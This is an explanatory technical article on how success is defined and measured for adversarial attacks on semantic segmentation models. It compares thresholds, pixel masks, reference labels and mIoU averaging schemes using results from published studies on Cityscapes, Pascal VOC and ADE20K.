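# When an adversarial attack on semantic segmentation and other structured outputs counts as successful

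## Adversarial attacks and label maps: the background

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model produce a wrong output. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and most of the field's methods and vocabulary date from that work. A semantic segmentation model instead labels every pixel, so its output for a street scene marks which pixels belong to the road, which to a car and which to a pedestrian.

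An attacker may make a segmentation model mislabel a hundred pixels, half the image or nearly all of it. The same model can look robust or defenceless depending on which of these outcomes counts as a successful attack. This problem is common to every task with structured output, where a prediction consists of many labels that all depend on the same input. Segmentation is a prominent case, although *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that its robustness has had less attention than that of classifiers.

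### One image, one label

As Akhtar and Mian (2018) recount in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a perturbation people can hardly see could completely change a classifier's prediction. They also found that the classifier was often highly confident in the wrong prediction, and that the same perturbation could cause errors in several networks.

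Write x for the image, which to a computer is a long list of colour values, and y for its correct label. The classifier f computes one score, or logit, for each of K possible classes and outputs the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of numbers as long as the first. An untargeted attack, in which the attacker only needs the label to be wrong, succeeds when

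argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ ≠ y,

that is, when the class with the highest score is no longer y. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t in advance, and the condition becomes argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ = t. Both are yes-or-no matters. To score an attack on a thousand images, one counts the images on which it worked.

The attacker must also keep δ small, because a large δ could turn the image into a picture of something else. The usual measure of size is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give the norm in units of 1/255, one step on that scale. A perturbation of size 4/255 may change every colour value in the image by at most four steps.

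Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tried perturbation sizes from 0.25/255 to 32/255. They stopped at 32/255 because the perturbation had become conspicuous, while even 0.25/255 caused some errors in every segmentation model they tested. An 8-bit image file stores only whole steps of 1/255, so an attacker using a quarter step has to give the model decimal values directly. Many perturbations in this literature also need decimal values, and they measure a model's sensitivity more than they describe an image someone could save and send.

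### A label for every pixel

A segmentation model classifies each pixel rather than the image as a whole. It computes K logits at every pixel and assigns the class with the highest one. With 19 classes, a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels produces about 40 million logits and 2.1 million labels. The grid of labels is called the label map. People also draw label maps, which researchers treat as the correct answers when they train and test a model.

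Three public collections of images with such hand-drawn maps supply most of the measurements:

- Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street scenes, photographed from a car in 27 cities, and evaluates models on 19 classes, as Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, describe.
- Pascal VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, review, has 20 object classes such as dog, bus and sofa, plus "background" for everything else; 2,913 of its training and validation images have pixel labels.
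- ADE20K, the work of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, covers about 25,000 everyday scenes, indoors and out, with a benchmark of 150 classes.

Human label maps are not fully consistent. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labeled twice by different annotators, and the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels. For ADE20K, Zhou and colleagues asked their single expert annotator to redo 61 images after six months, and only 82.4% of pixels got the same label again. The annotator sometimes drew an object's boundary differently, chose a different name (such as "truck" instead of "car" for a big car), or left out an object in one version. ADE20K's vocabulary was open-ended at the time, which made consistency harder than on Cityscapes. Still, a pixel counted as wrong in a test may be one that two careful people would label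 differently.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, carried the idea of an attack over to this setting. In their terms an image classifier has a single target, the whole image, while a segmentation model has as many targets as pixels, and they set out to make the prediction wrong on all of them:

argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ ≠ yᵢ for every pixel i.

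In one example, a network correctly marks the outline of a dog. After an attack that changes no colour value by as much as ten steps, the same network labels one region as a train and another as a person. A targeted attack on segmentation needs a whole label map as its target, such as one that marks everything as background.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Most of this research assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. This probably overstates what a real attacker would know, but it is a sensible assumption for testing how a model performs in the worst case. White-box access also lets the attacker compute gradients, which show whether slightly raising each colour value would make the model's output better or worse.

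The standard gradient-based method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for classifiers. The attacker fixes a maximum size ε and a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value of the current image.
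2. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.

In symbols, with Π for the third step,

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π( x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x₍ₜ₎, y)) ).

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss against the target label and reduces it. The method needs one change for segmentation, which is to combine the losses at all pixels into a single number that the attacker can increase. The obvious choice, as *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains, is the average over all pixels of −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class at pixel i. But a high average does not necessarily mean many wrong pixels, a mismatch that hardly arises in classification.

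An attack such as PGD can miss a perturbation that exists, so a failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from small classifiers and doesn't prove the conjecture even for those.

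The same loop also serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two optimisations,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ ranges over all perturbations of the permitted size. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The effect can be large. In tests on Pascal VOC by Matyasko and colleagues, an ordinary segmentation model kept 0.1% of its pixels right under an attack of size 1/255. An adversarially trained model of a different design still had 88.7% right at 4/255, down from 92.7% without an attack.

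### Pixel accuracy and intersection over union

The percentages in that comparison are pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly. The other common measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which looks at one class at a time. It divides the correctly labelled pixels of the class by all the pixels that either the model or the annotator gives that class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, FP the pixels it wrongly adds to the class, and FN the pixels of the class it misses. A strip of ten pixels, with R for road and C for car, shows how the two measures differ.

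| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | C | C |
| Model, no attack | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | C | C | R |
| Model, under attack | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

Without an attack, the model places the car one pixel too far to the left. Eight of ten labels are right, so pixel accuracy is 80%. For the car, three pixels are right, one is wrongly added and one is missing, which gives an IoU of 3/5, or 60%. The road's IoU is 5/7, or about 71%.

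The attack then removes the car. Pixel accuracy falls only to 60%, because the road pixels are all correct, while the road's IoU falls to 6/10 and the car's to zero. Accuracy alone makes the damage look moderate, even though the car is completely lost. Benchmarks usually report the mean IoU over all classes, or mIoU, which can be averaged over a set of images in more than one way.

### One perturbation, many labels

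The labels in a segmentation depend on shared input, so an attacker cannot change them one by one and must find a single perturbation δ that works for all of them at once. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes this in terms of constraints. The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier has to satisfy one constraint, that the label is wrong. On a Cityscapes image, an attack on segmentation has to satisfy more than two million, one for each pixel, and a change of colour that satisfies one may violate another.

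Attacking a segmentation model also takes more memory and time than attacking a classifier. For one of the models that Rony and colleagues attacked, computing the gradient of the scores for a single full-size image takes about 22 GiB of memory. Attacks that need up to a few seconds per image on a classifier can need tens or hundreds of seconds on a large segmentation model.

On the other hand, the labels are far from independent, because neighbouring pixels share their evidence. The network of Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, an influential early design, shows why. In its basic form it does not compute fresh scores for each pixel. It computes them on a coarse grid, one point for every 32 pixels in each direction, and each point draws on a window of the image 404 pixels wide. Two neighbouring windows therefore overlap over 372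 of their 404 columns. The network then fills in the pixels between grid points by blending the four nearest sets of scores. (A refined version in the same paper adds finer information, down to one point every eight pixels.)

An attacker who shifts the scores at one grid point also changes the labels of hundreds of pixels around it. This probably makes it easy to produce large patches of wrong labels and hard to produce a fine pattern of prescribed labels. It also means that wrong pixels can't be counted as independent failures, since a thousand of them in one patch may all come from one mistake.

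### One wrong pixel or all of them

Rony and colleagues call the notion of a successful attack "more ambiguous" in segmentation than in classification. The two obvious ways to extend the classification criterion are to require at least one wrong pixel, which nearly every attack achieves, or to require that every pixel be wrong, which nearly no attack achieves.

Under the lenient rule, a single wrong pixel makes an attack successful. The models that Rony and colleagues tested label between 94% and 97% of pixels correctly before any attack. At 96.4%, the figure for one of their Cityscapes models, a full-size image would contain about 75,000 wrong pixels if every pixel counted, so an attacker could succeed without changing the image. A second human annotator's labels would also count as a successful attack, since two trained people differ on 4% of a Cityscapes image. The rule could instead require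 a new error, meaning a pixel that was right before the attack and is wrong after it. But some pixel along an object's edge very likely has two top scores that are almost equal, and a tiny change to the image will flip its label.

Under the strict rule, an attack succeeds only if it leaves no pixel correct. Xie and colleagues wrote this rule into their algorithm, which runs until no pixel is correct or it reaches the iteration limit. According to Rony and colleagues, an attack on a dataset like Cityscapes rarely meets this rule even after hundreds of iterations, and the code that Xie's group released stops at 99%. Newer attacks come much closer. Matyasko and colleagues reduced an ordinary Cityscapes model's accuracy from 95.3% to 0.0% with a perturbation of 1/255. But a figure that rounds to 0.0% can still include almost 500 correct pixels per million, and under the strict rule a single correct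 pixel makes the attack a failure.

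## How many pixels must be wrong, and which pixels count

Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer can settle somewhere between one wrong pixel and no correct pixel. They measure what share of the pixels carry a wrong label under attack and declare success if that share is high enough. Rony and colleagues call the share the attack pixel success rate, or APSR. For an untargeted attack it is

APSR = Σᵢ mᵢ · [ argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ ≠ yᵢ ] / Σᵢ mᵢ.

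The square bracket equals 1 where the model's label at pixel i is wrong and 0 where it is right. The factor mᵢ equals 1 if pixel i counts and 0 if the evaluator leaves it out, and all these ones and zeros together make up the mask. In a targeted attack the bracket equals 1 where the model's label matches the target label tᵢ. The attack succeeds on an image if

APSR ≥ ν,

where ν is the success threshold, for example 99%.

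The evaluator has to choose ν, the mask m and the reference labels y. Changing any of them can turn a failure into a success even though the attacked output stays the same. The mask limits only which pixels are scored, so the attacker may still change the colours of pixels that don't count.

### What each threshold lets through

A full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels. If all of them count, an attack can succeed with a fraction 1 − ν of them still correct. The table compares that fraction with the size of an illustrative pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 120 tall, who covers 4,800 pixels, or 0.23% of the image.

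| Threshold ν | Pixels that may stay correct | Pedestrians that fit into them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 209,715 | 43 |
| 99% | 20,971 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 2,097 | less than half of one |
| 100% | 0 | none |

A threshold near 0 would count mistakes that a model makes without any attack. The Cityscapes model with 96.4% accuracy has an APSR of 3.6% before it is attacked. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) reports starting values between 4.00% and 6.84% for four networks on Cityscapes and 2.92% for one on Pascal VOC. These are averages, so a difficult image starts higher, and ν has to be well above them to be meaningful.

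The same error threshold is stricter on a dataset with fewer classes, because random labels are correct more often. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so a label drawn at random is wrong 94.7% of the time. A label map of random noise would therefore pass a 90% criterion on Cityscapes but fail a 99% one, although it contains no information about the scene. To reach 99%, the attacker has to do more than make the map useless and must steer the model away from the correct label almost everywhere. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, random labels are wrong on 99.3% of pixels and would pass the 99% criterion.

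Reducing APSR to a yes or no also discards information. Suppose one attack reaches an APSR of 98% on each of ten images, while a second reaches 100% on five of them and 50% on the rest. At ν = 99%, the first attack has a success rate of zero and the second 50%, yet the first has the higher average APSR (98% against 75%). Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, therefore treat the 99% criterion as a different problem from their own, which is to lower average pixel accuracy as far as possible.

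### Where the 99% comes from

The 99% threshold already appears in the code of Xie and colleagues, although their published algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), requires every pixel to be wrong. The results in the DAG paper suggest that the attack could not meet this stricter rule on every image. On 736 Pascal VOC images, it lowered one network's mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. The mIoU would have been zero if every pixel in every image had been wrong, so some pixels must have stayed correct, or become correct again when the program clipped the final colour values to the valid range.

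The discrepancy has carried over into later comparisons. Rony and colleagues tested DAG with the 99% stop. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, describe the version that continues until every pixel is wrong or 200 iterations have run. The two studies' results for "DAG" may therefore come from different procedures. DAG adds to its perturbation at each iteration, so stopping later will usually produce a larger one.

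Rony and colleagues required 99% of pixels to be wrong, both for their own attack and for every attack they compared it with. They admit that any threshold is "arbitrary", but defend theirs on security grounds, arguing that a model that is wrong on all but a few pixels has failed, whether or not the attacker met every constraint. They add that an attack that meets a lower threshold could also produce a poor segmentation, and that reaching 99% with very small perturbations shows how effective their attack is.

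It is reasonable to treat making 99% of pixels wrong as a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Any perturbation that does this also makes 90% of them wrong, so the smallest perturbation that reaches 90% can never be larger than the smallest that reaches 99%. An attacker who reaches 99% with a tiny perturbation has therefore shown that the model is fragile at every lower threshold too.

Even if a model resists every attempt to make 99% of its labels wrong, an attacker may still be able to make 95% wrong, which on Cityscapes is as bad as noise. The security argument gives no reason to call such a model robust. A 99% threshold is thus better suited to showing that an attack is strong than to showing that a model is safe, but papers often use it for both.

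### One pedestrian in a street scene

The word "few" in the security argument also doesn't specify which pixels may stay correct. Suppose an attack on a Cityscapes image mislabels everything except four pedestrians of the size above. Their 19,200 pixels fit inside the allowance, so the attack succeeds at the 99% threshold even though every pedestrian is labeled correctly. A driving system could hardly use the resulting map, so it is reasonable to say that the model has failed. But this success doesn't show whether an attacker can hide a pedestrian.

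Raising ν helps only a little. It must exceed 99.77% to rule out a successful attack that leaves every pixel of a 4,800-pixel pedestrian correctly classified, and 99.94% if the pedestrian is half as wide and half as tall. At such values, an attack fails if a few thousand pixels anywhere in the image, such as in the sky, remain correctly classified.

The attack of Rony and colleagues also builds the 1% allowance into its search. As the search proceeds, the attack ignores a growing share of the pixels it is furthest from flipping, up to 1% at the last iteration, so that it doesn't have to enlarge the perturbation for a few hard pixels. It chooses these pixels by how far ahead the correct label is, regardless of what they show. If a model classifies pedestrians with unusually high confidence, the attack may ignore pedestrian pixels.

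Suppose an attack erases one pedestrian and changes nothing else. The APSR is 0.23% if the label map was otherwise perfect, and about 3.8% if the model already got 3.6% of pixels wrong. No threshold on the whole image can handle this case, because a ν low enough to count the missing pedestrian as a success would also count an unattacked image that is slightly harder than average.

Real attacks that erase a class show the same effect. Maag and Fischer used one that removes people from Cityscapes scenes and tries to leave the rest of the label map unchanged. They report an APSR of around 15% on networks that get 5% to 7% of pixels wrong without any attack. If those pixels stayed wrong, they account for a third to a half of the score. A later study, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), also finds relatively low scores for attacks that turn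 every car or every pedestrian into street. APSR is low in these cases because of the attacker's goal, so it should not be read as a sign of robustness.

The remedy is to change the mask so that only the pedestrian's 4,800 pixels count. Erasing the pedestrian then gives an APSR of 100%, and a threshold of 90% allows up to 480 of those pixels to keep their original label. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) reports both the share of pixels the attacker wants to relabel that changed and the share of pixels the attacker wants to leave alone that kept their label. The two rates let an evaluator distinguish an attack that removes only a person from one that also changes the labels of the street.

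### Wrong compared with what

Unlike most of the others, that study counts a pixel as successfully attacked if its predicted label differs from the model's prediction on the unattacked image, often called the clean prediction. Xie, Rony, and Maag and Fischer all compare with the annotators' labels, or ground truth.

The ten-pixel strip of road and car from the previous section shows what changes.

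| Pixel | Annotator | Model, no attack | Model, under attack | Counts against ground truth | Counts against clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | road | road | road | no | no |
| 6 | road | car | road | no | yes |
| 7–9 | car | car | road | yes | yes |
| 10 | car | road | road | yes | no |

The APSR is 40% whether the prediction after the attack is compared with the ground truth or with the clean prediction, but the two comparisons count different pixels. The first credits the attacker with pixel 10, which was already wrong before the attack, and the second with pixel 6, where the attack corrected a mistake.

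The two scores can only disagree at pixels that the model got wrong without an attack. Everywhere else the clean prediction and the ground truth are the same label. If c is the share of counted pixels that are wrong before the attack, then

| APSR against ground truth − APSR against clean prediction | ≤ c.

For the model with 96.4% clean accuracy, c is 3.6%. That hardly matters if an attack scores about 50%, but it can decide the outcome at ν = 99%. An attack that makes 99% of pixels wrong against ground truth may have changed only 95.4% of the model's labels, because the other 3.6% were wrong from the start. It would then succeed when measured against ground truth but fail when measured against the clean prediction. Ground truth is usually the easier reference for the attacker, because pixels the model already got wrong count without being changed.

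Whether ground truth or the clean prediction is the better reference depends on the question. Comparing the attacked output with ground truth measures how accurate the label map is under attack, including the model's ordinary mistakes. Comparing it with the clean prediction isolates the effect of the perturbation and also works on unlabelled images, but a model with poor predictions that never change looks perfectly robust. The two references are also easy to mix up. Halmosi and colleagues define the smallest-perturbation problem in general terms by comparing the attacked output with the clean prediction, but score all their results against ground truth.

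The untargeted formula can understate the success of a targeted attack, because it counts a correctly predicted pixel as a failure even where the target has the same label. If the target agrees with the ground truth on a share a of the pixels, an attack that reproduces the target perfectly scores only 1 − a. Maag and Fischer used this formula to measure attacks that took the label map of a randomly chosen Cityscapes image as the target for other images, and the scores were around 50%. Street scenes resemble one another, so the target and the correct labels agree over much of the road and the sky. The later detection study also reports values near 50%, and says that two of its attacks made one network predict the whole target image "rather well". Those attacks would score much higher by the targeted formula, which counts matches with the target.

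### Pixels without a label

Annotators leave some pixels unlabelled. In Pascal VOC these are narrow strips along the edges of objects, and in Cityscapes they belong to a category called "void". The model still outputs a label for these pixels, but there is no reference label to check it against. Rony and colleagues therefore set mᵢ to 0 at these pixels during the attack and when they compute the APSR.

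Leaving the mask out would distort the score. Suppose 10% of a Cityscapes image is void and the model has no void class to predict. If the evaluator counts the void pixels, all of them are wrong, and a model that is 96.4% accurate on the rest has an APSR of about 13% before any attack, instead of 3.6%. With the mask, 1,887,437 pixels count, and at ν = 99% the attacker may leave up to 18,874 of them correct.

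The mask also excludes some of an attack's effects from the score. On Pascal VOC, it removes the pixels along object edges, which are probably the easiest for an attacker to flip because two classes often have similar scores there. It removes regions the annotators did not label as well, so an attack could make the model label a void region as a person without changing the score.

Researchers do not always make clear which pixels they masked. Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks. According to their supplementary material, the four that minimise the perturbation masked out "the background class" in every dataset, following Rony and colleagues. But Rony and colleagues describe masking only unlabelled regions. They also say that an untargeted attack on Pascal VOC amounts to predicting mostly non-background classes, which makes sense only if background pixels count.

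"Background" here seems to mean "unlabelled", judging by the scores Halmosi and colleagues report. With background pixels counted, the attack of Rony's group left 0.90% of pixels correct on an ordinary Pascal VOC model, which is about what an attack would leave if it aimed to make 99% of all labelled pixels wrong. If Rony's attack had ignored the background, many more background pixels would probably have kept their label. This matters because the background covers most of a typical Pascal VOC image.

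### Should the background count?

Unlike an unlabelled strip, the "background" of Pascal VOC is a proper label. Halmosi and colleagues put its share at 74% of the pixels in the validation set. For an image with that average share and a model that makes no mistakes before the attack, the mask decides almost everything:

| Output under attack | APSR, all pixels | APSR, objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Every object relabelled as background | 26% | 100% |
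| Background filled with false objects, real objects intact | 74% | 0% |
| Everything wrong | 100% | 100% |

An attack that makes the model label every object pixel as background fails at ν = 90% if all pixels count, but succeeds at ν = 100% if only object pixels count. To get 99% of all pixels wrong, the attacker has to make the model predict objects across nearly all of the background.

In a targeted attack, the same imbalance can help the attacker. Rony and colleagues used an all-background label map as their target on Pascal VOC. An accurate model already matches that target on about 74% of pixels before the attack, so the attacker only has to change the labels of the object pixels. As they expected, most attacks needed only small perturbations to reach this target.

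Croce and colleagues argue that every pixel must count, because a model should resist attack at all of them, whatever their correct label. Researchers commonly leave out background pixels when they train or test a segmentation model, but an attacker has no reason to leave those pixels alone. Croce and colleagues train their own models with background as an additional class.

They also tested whether learning a background class harms performance on ADE20K, where background means whatever lies outside the 150 benchmark classes. They trained one model on the 150 classes and another on those plus background, then scored both on the 150. The first was 80.4% accurate and the second 80.2%, with the same mIoU, so learning the extra class did almost no harm. When background pixels are also scored, the second model's accuracy drops to 75.5%, and its APSR before any attack rises from 19.8% to 24.5%.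 Scoring the background therefore makes a model look worse on ADE20K, but it makes a model look better on Pascal VOC, where background is the largest class and usually an easy one.

Halmosi and colleagues include background pixels in their main results but also report a score for the objects alone. They ran all ten attacks on each image at a perturbation size of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. The models in the table differ in training and architecture. Halmosi's group trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3, two older segmentation networks, entirely on attacked images. The last row shows a newer model by Croce's group.

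| Model (Pascal VOC) | All pixels: no attack | All pixels: attacked | Objects only: no attack | Objects only: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 79.12% | 46.15% | 38.46% | 9.06% |
| DeepLabv3 | 79.37% | 48.04% | 39.68% | 9.46% |
| Croce and colleagues, small | 93.10% | 70.57% | 88.53% | 55.50% |

Under attack, the PSPNet model classifies nearly half of all pixels correctly, but only about one in eleven object pixels, and the objects are the reason for having such a model. Part of this gap exists before the attack, since the model gets only 38.46% of object pixels right on unattacked images. But the attack also does proportionally more damage on objects, leaving 24% of the model's original accuracy there, compared with 58% over all pixels. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that this model and others like it essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

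No perturbation can change the output of a program that labels every pixel as background. Its accuracy under attack is 74%, higher than that of any model in the table, but its accuracy on the objects is zero. A robust accuracy of 46% or even 70% on Pascal VOC is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from the background.

This makes a strong case for scoring the objects separately, but it doesn't refute Croce and colleagues. A score for objects alone misses the opposite failure, in which the attack makes the model label an empty wall as people and buses. False objects don't affect that score unless they overlap real ones. Croce and colleagues are right that a model has to withstand such an attack, so background pixels must count somewhere, but that doesn't mean they belong in the same average as the objects. Reporting both scores, as Halmosi and colleagues do, covers both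 failures.

The object score also needs its own threshold. The PSPNet model gets 61.54% of object pixels wrong on average before any attack, so even ν = 60% would count the average unattacked image as a successful attack. The model by Croce's group gets 11.47% wrong before any attack. Both groups included the background in training, so including it does not by itself prevent a model from protecting objects. Halmosi and colleagues did not train a model without the background, so it is unclear whether their older networks would have protected objects better that way.

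## Measuring damage by accuracy and mIoU

Many studies set no success threshold. They fix the size of the perturbation, often at 8/255, attack every test image and report the model's remaining accuracy or mIoU. This avoids the all-or-nothing effect of a threshold, but a single figure for a whole test set depends on how pixels, classes and images are weighted, and a different weighting can reverse the ranking of two models.

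### Points lost and points left

Even with the metric settled, papers express the damage differently. *FSPGD* (2025), which concerns attacks that carry over from one model to another, gives mIoU before and after the attack and also discusses the difference between them. *Overlap-Aware Feature Learning for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2025) divides that difference by the clean score:

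robustness drop = (mIoU without attack − mIoU under attack) / mIoU without attack.

The choice matters when two models start from different levels. Halmosi and colleagues attacked both of these models on Pascal VOC at 8/255:

| Model | mIoU, no attack | mIoU, attacked | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, trained entirely on attacked images | 23.27% | 5.88% | 17.39 | 75% |
| Croce and colleagues, tiny | 72.09% | 32.79% | 39.30 | 55% |

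PSPNet looks more than twice as robust when damage is measured in points lost, but only because its score was so low before the attack. Measuring the loss as a share of the original score corrects for this, but still rates the program that labels every pixel as background as perfectly robust. The safest figure to report is the score under attack, alongside the score without an attack.

*SegTrans* (2025) reports an "attack success rate" computed from mIoU before and after the attack. For plain PGD against one DeepLabV3+ model on Pascal VOC, that rate is 37.93%. This does not mean that the attack succeeded on 38% of the images, as it would if success were defined by a threshold ν.

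### Pooling pixels or averaging images

There are two common ways to compute mIoU over a test set. Write TPₖ,ₙ, FPₖ,ₙ and FNₖ,ₙ for the TP, FP and FN counts of class k in image n. Pooled mIoU first adds up the counts from all N images and then computes one IoU per class:

pooled mIoU = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₙ TPₖ,ₙ / Σₙ (TPₖ,ₙ + FPₖ,ₙ + FNₖ,ₙ) ].

Per-image mIoU computes a score for each image and then averages the scores:

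per-image mIoU = (1/N) Σₙ [ average over the classes in image n of TPₖ,ₙ / (TPₖ,ₙ + FPₖ,ₙ + FNₖ,ₙ) ].

Suppose one test image shows a large bird of 10,000 pixels and another a small bird of 100 pixels. Under attack, the model still labels 9,000 pixels of the large bird correctly but misses the small bird altogether, and it adds no false bird pixels. For the class "bird",

pooled IoU = 9,000 / (10,000 + 100) = 0.89,

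per-image mean = (9,000/10,000 + 0/100) / 2 = 0.45.

Had the small bird survived intact, the pooled IoU would have been 0.90. Losing a whole bird costs one point.

Real datasets have the same imbalance. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Cityscapes in which one car's side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels and another whole car covers about 1,000. Missing the mirror therefore lowers a pooled score about twice as much as missing the entire second car.

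Averaging over images only helps when the large and the small object are in different images. If both birds were in the same photograph, the per-image IoU would be 0.89 again. A street scene may well contain ten cars of very different sizes. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a score for each object. An object's correct and missed pixels are easy to count where annotators have outlined each object separately. False positives don't belong to any particular object, so Wang and colleagues divide them among the objects of that class in proportion to size. For two birds in one photograph, this brings the average back to 0.45.

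### Small classes and small objects

Rony and colleagues call mIoU "biased towards small regions" and instead measure APSR, which treats every pixel alike. Halmosi and colleagues seem to make the opposite criticism, that pooled mIoU is insensitive to the loss of small objects. Both are right, because the two biases arise at different steps of the same calculation.

Mean IoU gives each class the same weight however few pixels it has, so mislabeling a pixel of a rare class usually lowers it far more than mislabeling a pixel of a common one. This is the bias that Rony's group had in mind. For example, a model might label every pixel correctly on a test set with 19 classes, in which road covers 1,000,000 pixels and traffic lights cover 10,000. Ignoring the false positives that errors create in other classes, an attack that makes 10,000 road pixels wrong lowers the road's IoU by one point and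 mIoU by about 0.05 points, while one that makes 10,000 traffic-light pixels wrong lowers that class's IoU to zero and mIoU by 5.3 points.

Pooled mIoU favours rare classes and, within each class, large objects. In the class "traffic light", a nearby light of 5,000 pixels gets a hundred times the weight of a distant one of 50. Pixel accuracy corrects for neither class frequency nor object size, so the most common classes dominate it.

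The organisers of the Pascal VOC challenge changed their metric because of a related problem. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2007 edition used mean class accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes. This measure ignores false positives, so a model could raise its score by drawing objects too large. The challenge switched to pooled mIoU in 2008, and it became the standard metric for most later datasets too.

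Rony and colleagues also object that a low mIoU doesn't show how close an attack came to making every pixel wrong, a problem that changing the averaging wouldn't fix. The PSPNet model in the table above has an mIoU of 5.88% under attack, but in a separate evaluation run that aimed at accuracy, it still labelled 46% of pixels correctly.

### Classes that are missing from an image

The per-image formula often leaves the IoU of some classes undefined, which the pooled formula rarely does. Pascal VOC has 21 classes including background, and a typical photograph contains two or three. If neither the annotator nor the model marks a class in an image, its IoU is 0/0. Halmosi and colleagues give a formula that divides by the full number of classes for every image, without defining the IoU in these cases. For tasks with many classes, Wang and colleagues explicitly skip every class that is missing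 from the ground truth, even if the model predicts it somewhere in the image.

Other rules give very different scores under attack. Suppose an image contains background and a bird, each with an IoU of 0.9. The attack makes the model mislabel a few scattered pixels as five other classes, too few to change either IoU noticeably.

| Treatment of a class the annotator did not mark | Before the attack | After the attack |
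|---|---|---|
| Always skip it | 90% | 90% |
| Skip it, unless the model predicts it; then score 0 | 90% | 26% |
| Score 1 if the model does not predict it, 0 if it does | 99% | 75% |

False objects barely affect the score under the first rule, while under the second a few wrong pixels can greatly lower the score of an otherwise good label map. Per-image scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states its rule.

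### How far the two averages diverge under attack

Halmosi and colleagues computed both averages on Pascal VOC, again with their ten attacks combined.

| Model | Pooled: no attack | Pooled: attacked | Per-image: no attack | Per-image: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, tiny | 72.09% | 32.79% | 74.07% | 13.20% |
| Croce and colleagues, small | 73.53% | 32.66% | 75.11% | 12.89% |
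| PSPNet, trained entirely on attacked images | 23.27% | 5.88% | 36.10% | 13.31% |

The two models from Croce's group keep more than five times as much pooled mIoU as PSPNet, but all three models end up at about 13% per-image mIoU. The pooled figures seem fairly reproducible, since Croce and colleagues themselves measured 34.6% for the tiny model and 36.4% for the small one, with fewer attacks and differently cropped images.

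Halmosi's group suggests that Croce's models learn to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. They found that, under attack, the small model and PSPNet have very similar histograms of single-image scores, with very low scores on many images, although their pooled scores are far apart. In their example with two bird photographs, the attack completely deletes the small birds from the predicted label maps, while the large bird survives better, especially in the tiny model's output.

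The label maps are good evidence that this happens. But lost small objects probably can't explain the whole fall to 13%. The supplement to the paper lists each attack separately, and one of them, PDPGD, barely harms the tiny model by the other measures:

| Tiny model | No attack | PDPGD alone | Worst of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75% | 92.37% | 71.84% |
| Pooled mIoU | 72.09% | 69.07% | 32.79% |
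| Per-image mIoU | 74.07% | 20.02% | 13.20% |

An attack that lowers the model's accuracy by 0.4 points thus accounts for 54 of the 61 points by which per-image mIoU falls. Deleting objects could not alone cause a drop this large. In an image with background and one kind of object, removing the object entirely would leave the background's IoU high, and the average would be near 45%.

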